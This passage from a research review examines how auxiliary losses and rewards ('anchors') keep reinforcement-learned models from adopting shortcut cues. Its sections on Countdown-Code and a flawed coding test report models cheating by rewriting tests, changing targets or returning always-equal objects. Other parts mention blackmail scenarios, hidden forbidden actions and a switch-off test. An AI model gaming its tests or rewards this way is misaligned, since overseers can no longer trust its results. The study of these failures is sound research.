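L = Σ_n log(1 + exp(−y_n f_n)) + (μ/2) Σ_n f_n²,

where f_n is the output for example n, y_n is its label (+1 or −1) and μ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty prevents the network from becoming very confident on the basis of one feature, so there are still errors from which it can learn others.

One test used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%. The best possible score was 75% because some labels were deliberately wrong. In another test, networks had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs where hair colour was correlated with gender. The penalty raised accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, from 40.4% to 83.2%, but lowered average accuracy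 from 94.6% to 91.6%.

The digit network still learned the colour cue despite the penalty. On coloured images with no digit, it followed colour as closely as the ordinary network did, and both got 9.4% right. But it was less confident in those answers, so when a digit was present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour. The paper compares this to learning from a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but relying on them removes the incentive to learn chess.

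The penalty has a practical drawback when the competing cue is unknown, because the researchers used the test condition to tune its weight for the digits. The penalty also treats all features alike, so it gives the intended cue a chance to develop but does not favour that cue.

### A theorem about learning the shortcut first

The almost-linear network in that proof leaves out much of how real networks learn features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network without that simplification.

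Each input in their model is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. Neither value predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label except in a share α of examples. The remaining values are noise.

The network has one hidden layer, and ordinary gradient steps on fresh batches train both layers together. The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a sufficiently wide hidden layer and large batches. Its most restrictive assumption is that α is much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of examples in which the cues disagree shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer.

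Under these conditions, LaBonte and Muthukumar consider a network trained for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. With high probability, its accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on examples where the shortcut matches the label and at most d^(−C) on the rest, for some positive constant C. For long inputs, the network is therefore almost always wrong when the cues disagree.

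In the proof, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly a factor of √d. Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly, it also scales down the growth of the XOR weights by a factor of roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin, a measure of how strongly the output favours the correct label on examples where the cues agree. This factor is about 0.14 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4.

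The theorem does not apply if α stays fixed as d grows. In that case, the examples that the shortcut gets wrong stop the margin from growing beyond about

m* = log((1 − α)/α).

For a simplified network with a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the XOR weights then grow at the rate

R = 2α(1 − α)m*.

This gives 0.40 when the cues disagree in 10% of examples, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. Cutting the share from 10% to 0.1% slows learning almost thirtyfold. In simulations of the full network with 100 inputs and a large enough α, several hidden units learned XOR after around 500 steps, while others continued to follow the shortcut.

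The maze agents from the previous section behaved similarly. In the dish game, those trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels recovered gradually during very long training. The match is suggestive, but the theorem covers neither reinforcement learning nor deep networks.

Neither analysis includes an anchor, but both imply that an anchor is most useful if its gradient stays large after the task loss has become small. An auxiliary head can provide such a gradient, but only for encoding the cue. The layers that would have to use the cue still depend on the task gradient, which by then is small.

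### When adding rewards together erases the anchor

GRPO has a similar shortage of gradient when all the responses to a question are correct. If a model succeeds 98% of the time and writes eight independent responses, this happens in 0.98⁸, or 85%, of groups. An added reward, such as the penalty for needless searches, may then be the only thing that distinguishes the responses. In other groups, GRPO's calculation can hide the added reward.

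*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. One reward could be for a correct answer and the other could be an anchor. GRPO adds the rewards before it computes the advantages. The calculation here uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.

- With totals of 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The advantages are −0.5/0.71 = −0.71 and 0.5/0.71 = 0.71.
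- With totals of 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are −1/1.41 = −0.71 and 1/1.41 = 0.71.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards preserves only which total is higher. The higher-scoring response therefore gets the same credit whether it is correct, satisfies the anchor, or does both.

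GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are the normalised advantages and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. With equal weights, a response that earns one more reward than the other gets 0.71, and one that earns both gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

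In larger groups, the anchor's influence under GRPO depends on how much the other rewards vary. Suppose two of four responses satisfy an anchor worth 0.1. If one response that satisfies the anchor and one that doesn't are correct, the standard deviation of the total reward is 0.58, and satisfying the anchor raises a response's advantage by 0.1/0.58 = 0.17. If all four are correct, the standard deviation is only 0.058 and the difference is 1.73, ten times as large. GRPO therefore does not keep the anchor at the weight the developers chose. With GDPO and an anchor weight of 0.1, the difference is 0.17 in both groups before the final rescaling. This makes the weight more predictable but removes the boost that GRPO gives the anchor when the outcome reward has stopped providing a gradient.

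GDPO's separate normalisation of the rewards does not resolve a direct conflict between them. Suppose the first two of three responses are correct and only the third satisfies the anchor. Each response then has a total reward of 1, so GRPO provides no gradient. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO can still learn. With equal weights, however, GDPO's advantages for correctness (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15) cancel those for the anchor (−0.58, −0.58 and 1.15).

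Rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1 leave more room for improvement. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) scored image captions for accuracy, completeness and fluency. They prove that GRPO cannot distinguish captions with the same total score, even when their individual scores differ. Normalising each score separately usually does distinguish them, because a given difference then counts for more on a score that varies less within the group.

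### How well separate normalisation worked

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for the right format and another for the right calls. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and it formatted 76.3% and 80.7% of its responses correctly. A 3B model's accuracy was 39.2% with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO. When GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the 1.5B model learned to make the calls about as well as before but never produced the correct format.

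Models were then rewarded for solving mathematics problems and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult competition, a 1.5B model scored 29.8% before this training, 23.1% after training with GRPO, and 29.4% after training with GDPO. GDPO kept nearly all of the model's original score while cutting the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%.

An independent comparison is less favourable to GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with seven rewards, for properties such as passing every test and running quickly. Their method keeps GRPO's summed reward but changes the divisor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed reward, which depends on each reward's variance and how the rewards vary together, so a reward with a wide range can dominate it. In an example with three rewards, one accounted for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO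 instead uses correlations, which do not depend on range. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO only at 7B. None of these rewards was an anchor for a particular cue, so the results concern how well a model can satisfy several rewards at once. Reliance on a cue may follow a different pattern.

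The mathematics experiments also showed that a model can improve on an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. With both methods, the 1.5B model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. In a 7B model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the share of overlong responses, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25.

Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, the 7B model's AIME score rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same condition could prevent an easily satisfied anchor from displacing the task reward, but it would not prevent gaming. In the worked example where gaming loses only 0.01, giving the anchor reward only for correct answers would leave gaming with a higher score (0.98 × 1.1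 − 0.01 = 1.068) than real reliance (0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045).

### Sending the vision reward only to the vision encoder

Another option is to let each reward train a different part of the model. A vision-language model has an encoder that processes the image, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. An ordinary outcome reward penalizes the encoder for the language model's arithmetic mistakes, even when the encoder represented the diagram correctly.

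Cho and colleagues address this with module-specific policy optimization (MSPO). For each training problem, they prepare a checklist of questions about visible facts, such as the length marked on a line. A training step has four parts:

1. The model answers the original problem 12 times and the checklist 12 times.
2. Each attempt at the checklist earns a positive reward if more than 70% of its answers are correct and a negative one otherwise. The size of the reward depends on how strong the evidence is. Five correct answers out of five earn 0.76, while one out of one earns only 0.02.
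3. The method normalises these rewards within the group and multiplies them by 0.9√(u(1 − u)), where u is the share of correct answers to the original problem.
4. The result updates only the encoder. The outcome reward updates only the projector and the language model.

Over seven benchmarks, a 3B model averaged 37.2% with MSPO and 35.2% with GRPO, which uses the outcome reward alone. At 7B, the averages were 44.0% and 42.0%. The gain at 3B depended on using the two rewards to train different parts of the model. When both rewards trained every part, the average was 34.0%, lower than with GRPO. When the vision reward trained the projector as well as the encoder, the average was 35.4%.

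Cho and colleagues also counted correct checklist answers on problems held out from training. The MSPO model gave 7,084, which was 175 more than the PAPO model, so its perception improved slightly by this measure.

MSPO does not ensure that the language model uses what the encoder provides, because only the outcome reward trains the language model. The multiplier in the third step can also switch the anchor off. If a competing cue lets the model solve a problem every time, u is 1 and the multiplier is zero, so the encoder learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if the model never solves it, which concentrates training on problems of intermediate difficulty.

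### Shaping rewards that cannot break a tie

Developers often add rewards to speed up learning, such as a reward for progress towards a goal, but these can change what the agent learns to do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent rewarded for making progress on a bicycle rode in circles to collect the reward repeatedly instead of going to the goal.

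Potential-based shaping avoids this. Developers assign each state s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

Σ_t γ^t F_t = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If every final state has zero potential, the total is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy receives the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other form of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

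Suppose an agent starts three steps from a coin, γ is 1, and the potential is minus the distance to the coin. The agent gains 1 for each step closer and loses 1 for each step away, so it gains 3 in total by reaching the coin and nothing by going in circles. If it moves one step closer and then hits an obstacle that ends the episode, it gains 1 for the first step and 0 − (−2) = 2 for the last, because the final state has a potential of zero. Its total is 3, the same as for reaching the coin.

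*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the condition on final states is essential in episodes of finite length, and that when it holds, the shaped task ranks all policies in the same order as the original task. Two policies that were tied before shaping therefore stay tied. An anchor has to change the ranking, so potential-based shaping cannot serve as one, whatever its weight.

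Potential-based shaping can change the speed of learning, depending on the choice of potential, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with value estimates based on the potential. A good potential could help in a task like Allchin's parity problem, where an agent cannot succeed without the intended information but rarely learns it from reward alone.

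Better starting estimates could also influence which of two tied policies an agent finds first, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Even that influence is unlikely in the original CoinRun levels. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so running right brings the agent closer to it just as seeking the coin does, and a potential based on distance to the coin would add the same reward for both policies at every step.

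## Whether the effect lasts after the anchor is removed

Developers may want to use an anchor only early in training, since labels are expensive and language models usually go through several training stages, each with its own objective. Most of the experiments described so far cannot show whether the effect would last after the anchor was removed, because the researchers kept the anchor until training ended and then measured the result. This is true of the gaze losses, task scrubbing, PAPO and the penalty for needless searches.

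The two-input classifier from the discussion of attribution maps gives a first idea of whether the effect lasts. Its output depends on w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the intended cue and x₂ the competing one, and training with the anchor gave it the weights (4, 0). If the anchor is then removed, the loss has the same gradient for both weights because the two cues always agree in training, so plain gradient descent changes the weights equally. If further training raises their sum from 4 to 6, they become (5, 1). A classifier trained from zero without the anchor would reach (3, 3). When the cues conflict, the first classifier still gives the intended cue's answer a probability of 0.98, while the second gives it 0.5.

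Weight decay can undo this protection. It shrinks the larger weight faster, and the loss gradient then raises both weights equally, so they converge. The protection can also fail if the competing cue predicts the label better than the intended one, because the gradients are then unequal and every step favours the competing cue. In theory, an early anchor can therefore have a lasting effect when both cues lead to the same reward, but its effect should fade when the competing cue leads to a higher reward.

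### Maze agents with two goals in turn

Brown and Young studied how much early training still affects behaviour after later training. Both stages used ordinary reinforcement learning with no auxiliary loss, so the study is only an analogy for removing an anchor. Agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other move. The goal had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents each trained on one goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of eight red or black goals, which produced 96 two-stage agents.

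The tests used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. For each of the 276 possible pairs, the researchers recorded which object the agent reached first. From these choices they calculated a score for every object, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training.

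The first goal's features kept much of their value to the agent after the second stage, even when the second goal shared neither feature. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young compared these agents with others that had the same training history, except that another feature replaced the one being tested. The comparison agents valued the tested feature much less.

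When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more than they would have after the second stage alone, and valued the second goal's new feature less. For example, an agent trained first to pursue a red object of another shape and then to pursue red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of the stages could also change the final preferences considerably, but only if the goals shared a feature.

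The learning curves suggest why. Reward often dropped when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. In some runs it did not drop at all, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. Such an agent makes few mistakes from which it could learn the new feature.

Each agent had only one training run, though the many combinations of goals partly make up for this. A more important limit is that the first goal never appeared in these agents' second-stage mazes, so they never lost reward by pursuing it. The result shows that old preferences can survive further training when agents have no opportunity to act on them.

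### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's model of these effects is called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters, and simulates how training changes those numbers. In the model's simplest form, all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect each other. An object's value is then the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on a goal raises that goal's value to a target of 1/τ. The constant τ represents how far agents fall short of pursuing their goal perfectly.

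Let w be the list of feature values, and let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. Training changes w to

w′ = w + φ · (1/τ − φ·w) / ‖φ‖².

The expression in brackets is the shortfall, the difference between the target and the goal's current value. Each goal has two features, so ‖φ‖² is 2 and each feature receives half of the shortfall.

Suppose the target is 2 and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then worth 1 because it is red, so a second stage on red crosses adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. The table compares this training history with three others.

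| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third row reproduces all three effects. Diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and cross ends with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Blue has no value for this agent, so a blue diamond is worth 1 and a blue cross 0.5. The model makes the probability of each outcome proportional to e^v, where v is the outcome's value, and reaching neither object has a value of 0. Given a choice between the two objects, the agent goes to the diamond 51% of the time and to the cross 31%, even though its most recent training rewarded it for reaching crosses.

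The full model also estimates how readily agents learn each feature and how features affect one another. By its fitted values, an agent starting from zero and trained on a red cross would place about two-thirds of the value on the shape and one-third on the colour.

Brown and Young fitted the model to single-stage agents and used it to predict the choices of two-stage agents. The average KL divergence between predicted and actual choices was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assuming every outcome was equally likely. A version that left out the first stage scored 0.264, so the early training mattered. A version that included both goals but not their order scored 0.202, which suggests that order mattered less than which goals an agent had trained on.

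The model also implies that an old preference weakens once it loses reward. If an unrewarded object is present during training, the agent's values move in the direction

(1 − P_g)φ_g − P_dφ_d,

where P_g and P_d are the probabilities of going to the goal and to the other object, and φ_g and φ_d are their features. The second term lowers the value of the unrewarded object's features, and it is largest when the agent often goes there. By analogy, later training should wear away an anchor's effect fastest in situations where following the intended cue earns less.

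### The parallel with blocking

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a light and a tone then appear together before the food, the rat learns little about the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains this by making the change in each cue's strength proportional to

outcome − total prediction from all the cues present.

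The light already predicts the food, so this difference is close to zero and the tone gains almost nothing. Brown and Young note that the shortfall in latent policy gradients has the same role. They also compare the effect to gradient starvation, in which a network that already succeeds with one cue has little gradient left for learning another.

If blocking applies to anchors, their timing matters. An anchor used from the start could establish the intended cue and leave the policy few errors from which to learn the competing one. If developers add the same anchor after a shortcut has formed, the task reward contributes little, so the anchor has to supply almost all of the gradient toward the intended cue.

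### Reasoning taught before reinforcement learning

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues removed the extra signal and continued training. They chose eight puzzles on which their 3-billion-parameter model had ended with almost no causal importance of reasoning (CIR, how much the answer depends on the written reasoning) or sufficiency of reasoning (SR, whether an outside reader can reach the same answer from it). A stronger model wrote solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the smaller model to reproduce the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers, and then applied reinforcement learning with only the outcome reward.

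| Worked solutions used | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

During reinforcement learning, CIR fell from about 0.1 and SR from about 0.2 without worked solutions, but both rose with them, even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. A 1.5B model showed much the same pattern, and its gains mostly lasted or grew.

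The outcome reward probably helped preserve the effect. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them, so the new way of reasoning evidently brought more reward. The experiment is good evidence that a brief early signal can lead a model to a strategy that the reward then sustains. It does not test whether the effect would last if the model received just as much reward for answering without that reasoning.

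### Removing examples of a shortcut

Countdown-Code is a harder test because cheating earns its ordinary reward. When the supervised training data included a few cheating examples, a 7B model ended up cheating on almost every problem after reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then removed those examples before supervised training and ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the share of genuine solutions reached about 78%.

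Even the models that had trained on cheating examples began reinforcement learning with cheating rates near zero, so a simple test beforehand would not have revealed this risk. A small difference in those rates could still matter, because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. Each training step used 256 responses, eight for each of 32 problems. A model that cheats once in 1,000 responses would cheat about once every four steps, while one that cheats once in a million would cheat about once every 3,900 steps, and the whole run lasted only a few hundred. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how removing a few examples could keep a shortcut from ever earning a reward.

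Training on clean examples does not guarantee that a model won't learn to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues also trained eight models with reinforcement learning without the supervised stage, and two of them learned to cheat on their own. One, a 3B model, reached a cheating rate of 60.7%. It usually changed the target number to one it could reach, whereas the 7B model that had seen cheating examples rewrote the test. Early training thus influenced how a model cheated as well as how often.

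Differences in early training also do not always last. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, with cheating in 5%, 10% or 20% of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, cheating eventually rose to about 80% whichever set was used, and a larger share of cheating examples only made it start sooner. In the other two models, a gap remained, with cheating levelling off at about 19% and 40% for the 5% set, compared with about 45% to 52% for the larger shares.

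A learned behaviour can also depend on something in the input. When Khalifa and colleagues described the loophole in every training prompt, the models cheated almost every time. The cheating nearly disappeared when the description was removed at test time, which was the aim of the method, known as inoculation prompting. A desirable behaviour could disappear in the same way if developers use an instruction to steer a model towards the intended cue during training and later drop the instruction.

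### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from a starting model. With π₀ as the starting model and β as the weight of the penalty, training maximises

J = E[r] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀).

PAPO rewards a divergence of this kind, whereas here training tries to keep it small. The policy that maximises J is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

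so the new probability of a response y depends on its old probability as well as its reward.

Suppose 90% of the starting model's responses follow the intended cue and 10% follow the competing one. If both kinds earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both and their shares don't change. If responses that follow the competing cue earn 0.03 more, their share rises to 13% with β = 0.1, to 69% with β = 0.01, and to almost 100% with β = 0.001. A strong penalty (a large β) can therefore preserve the effect of an earlier anchor, but only if π₀ is the model produced by the anchored stage.

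The penalty preserves unwanted behavior in the same way. If 90% of the starting model's responses follow the competing cue, and responses that follow the intended cue get 0.03 more reward, then with a β of 0.1 the intended cue's share can rise only from 10% to 13%.

The penalty also protects incompletely because it compares outputs only on training inputs. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, a CoinRun agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right choose nearly the same actions, so an agent could switch from one rule to the other with almost no increase in divergence. The penalty works better when the cues lead to visibly different responses, such as solving a problem or rewriting its test. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Khalifa and colleagues varied this penalty, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

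### Evidence from frontier models

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how widely such training carries over, using fictional scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically, for example by blackmail, to achieve its assigned goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A dataset about a tenth of the size, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved results on a broader assessment. The researchers measured these results directly after supervised training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports notable cases of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems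 and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study how its models work internally, partly to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

To see whether early gains last, Kutasov and colleagues gave a smaller model four kinds of initial training, three of which included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. All four versions then went through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that began better behaved kept their lead. However, the reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, so both stages encouraged similar behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would prevent a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it.

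OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to removing the anchor. One model about the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, a second on the same number about systems that chose badly, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first model still gave the best answers and the second the worst. The first two models did about equally well on five of seven tests of behaviour in conversation, and each did better on one of the other two. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which they acted as agents.

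The gap on the multiple-choice questions means that reinforcement learning had not completely erased the documents' influence. On the other tests, that influence may have been too narrow to matter, or later training may have outweighed it, since scores on most of the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning regardless of which documents a model had seen. The result may differ from Anthropic's because the later training targeted harmlessness in only one of the two studies, but the two companies also used different documents and models.

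## How protection changes with model size and skill

Researchers have tested most anchors on fairly small models, so developers who want to use them on larger ones need to know whether the protection carries over. Three things tend to change together as models grow, and each can affect an anchor differently. Capacity, or how much the network can represent, increases. Skill at the task usually improves. Developers may also train a larger model for longer, which increases optimisation, meaning how far training has pushed the policy towards higher reward.

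### Separating size, skill and optimisation

Models of the same size can differ greatly in skill. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned small safety games into text and tested language models on them without telling the models the goal. In Boat Race, stepping on arrow tiles earns reward, but a hidden score measures progress around the circuit, which is what the designers want. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 48.4 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters, averaged −9.1, and allowing it longer responses did not help. Even when the researchers told it to complete laps, it reached only 22.0.

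Low skill can also look like protection. Another game tests whether an agent accepts being switched off. The Thinking model scored very well, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. A model that understood the tile might have avoided it.

The amount of training matters even when the model stays the same. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on problems with a flawed test. The model could pass by solving the problem or by a trick, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything. Its score on a complete set of tests rose to 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12, while its score on the flawed test climbed to 0.86. By the end, its cheating rate was close to 65%. Anyone comparing this model at step 100 with a larger one trained for longer could mistake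 the effect of extra training for that of size.

Optimising too hard against a reward model eventually harms performance on the true objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that the relationship between optimisation and true performance changes smoothly with the reward model's number of parameters.

### How a wide layer can undo an auxiliary loss

An auxiliary loss influences a policy through the layers that it shares with the main loss. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, explain why this influence can disappear when those layers are wide. In their model, several tasks share a layer B with r units, and each task i has its own output weights A_i. With linear units, training minimises

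L = Σ_i ‖X_i B A_i − y_i‖²,

where X_i contains the inputs for task i and y_i its labels. Let θ_i be the best solution for task i alone. Wu and colleagues prove that if r is at least the number of tasks, there is an optimum at which B A_i = θ_i for every task. Each task then has the solution it would have reached by itself, and nothing transfers between them.

A two-task example shows what this means for an anchor. Let x₁ be the intended cue and x₂ the competing cue. Each is +1 or −1, and they agree in 90% of training examples. The main label always equals x₂, and the auxiliary label equals x₁. The anchor weight λ multiplies the auxiliary loss.

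| Shared units | λ | Main output | Main output when x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any positive value | x₂ | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50x₁ + 0.50x₂ | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.73x₁ + 0.16x₂ | 0.57 |

With two shared units, one can represent x₁ and the other x₂. Both losses are then zero, so raising λ changes nothing, and the main output does not depend on the intended cue. With one shared unit, both outputs must be multiples of the same number. A large enough λ makes that number depend mostly on x₁, so the main output follows the intended cue when the cues conflict. This lowers accuracy on the main task, because the main output now has the wrong sign in the 10% of training examples where the cues disagree.

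The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. It also allows an anchor to matter when the cues always agree, as in CoinRun, because the main loss then has many equally good minima and the shared features could influence which one training finds.

Wu and colleagues recommend giving the shared layer fewer units than the tasks would need separately, since this forces the tasks to share units. But sharing may still do harm. In one simulation, two tasks had almost identical solutions, but their inputs varied in different directions. Adding the second task worsened performance on the first until the second had enough data.

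### When the shared layer is too small

A layer can also be too small to hold what both losses require. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, derives a limit that measures capacity in bits instead of units. Let Z be the shared representation and Y_t the label for task t. The mutual information I(Z; Y_t) is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about that label. If Z carries at most C bits of information about the input, then

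Σ_t I(Z; Y_t) ≤ C + TC.

TC is total correlation, which measures how much information the labels share. It equals the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy.

In the two-task example, each label has an entropy of 1 bit. Because the labels agree 90% of the time, their joint entropy is 1.47 bits, and TC is 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. A layer needs at least 1.47 bits to keep all the information about both labels. If it can hold only 1 bit, the amounts of information it keeps about each label add up to at most 1.53 bits. It could keep x₁ and retain only 0.53 bits about the main label, or keep x₂ and lose much of the intended cue. If the main loss outweighs the anchor, the network will probably keep x₂.

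More generally, if each of T labels is to keep b bits, the layer needs

C ≥ Tb − TC.

Ten unrelated 1-bit labels take 10 bits to represent, so a small network given more and more anchors eventually loses information about something else. Khan suggests giving unrelated tasks some private capacity. For an anchor, this could defeat the purpose, because private capacity would let the main task use the competing cue.

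Layers in current language models have thousands of units, so an auxiliary loss with a few labels is more likely to leave the main output unchanged than to take capacity from the main task. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, which are small modules added to a frozen model, may be an exception. Khan treats these adapters as a channel with limited capacity.

### Depth and the preference for available cues

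Size can also change which cue a network prefers without any anchor. Hermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 on synthetic data in which the intended cue was right 90% of the time and the competing cue 85%, but the competing cue was 64 times as strong in the input. They measured reliance by comparing how closely a network's answers followed each cue alone. When cues are correlated, even the best possible classifier depends somewhat on the weaker one, so they subtracted that amount:

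bias = reliance(network) − reliance(best classifier).

On the same data, networks with more layers showed more of this bias. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. These networks were small and trained on 3,200 examples with only two underlying features, so the size of the effect in a modern policy is unknown.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) suggests a possible reason for the effect of depth. In image models, early layers contributed most to encoding the competing cue, while late layers contributed most to losing the intended one. Each extra layer may therefore be another place where the intended cue can be lost. This inference rests on differences between layers, not on a comparison of shallow and deep networks.

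### Rare groups in large networks

The clearest example of protection weakening with size is also several years old. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained image classifiers on the hair-colour task from the discussion of gradient starvation, where gender was the competing cue. To counter the correlation, they gave rare groups, such as blond men, more weight in the loss:

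L = average of ℓ_i / p_g,

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and p_g is the share of training examples in its group. Each group then counts equally.

The researchers kept this weighting fixed and increased the network's width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a test error of 25.6% on its worst group. For networks wide enough to fit every training example, that error exceeded 60%, even though average error fell. Results were similar for photographs of birds, where the competing cue was the background. The best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted the training data perfectly. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so added capacity took away the weighting's benefit.

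Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A large network can follow the competing cue and memorise the rare examples that contradict it, whereas a small network that follows the cue makes heavily penalised errors on those examples. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, the example weights have little further effect. In the simple classifier they analyse, training leads to the same solution with or without the weights.

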